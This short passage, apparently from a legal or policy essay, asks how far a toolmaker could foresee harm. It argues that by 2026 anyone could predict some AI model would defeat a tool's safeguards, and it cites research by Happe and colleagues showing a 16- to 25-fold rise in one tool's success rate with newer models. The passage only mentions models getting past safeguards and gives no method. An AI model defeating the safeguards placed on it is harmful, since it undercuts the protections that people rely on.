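How much this limit protects someone depends on how precisely they had to foresee the harm. The toolmaker could not have predicted which model would defeat his safeguards, or how, but by 2026 he could easily have predicted that some model would. According to Happe and colleagues, the success rate of one existing tool rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025. Someone who released such an agent in 2023 could honestly say he had not expected such an increase, but anyone who releases one now has already seen it happen.
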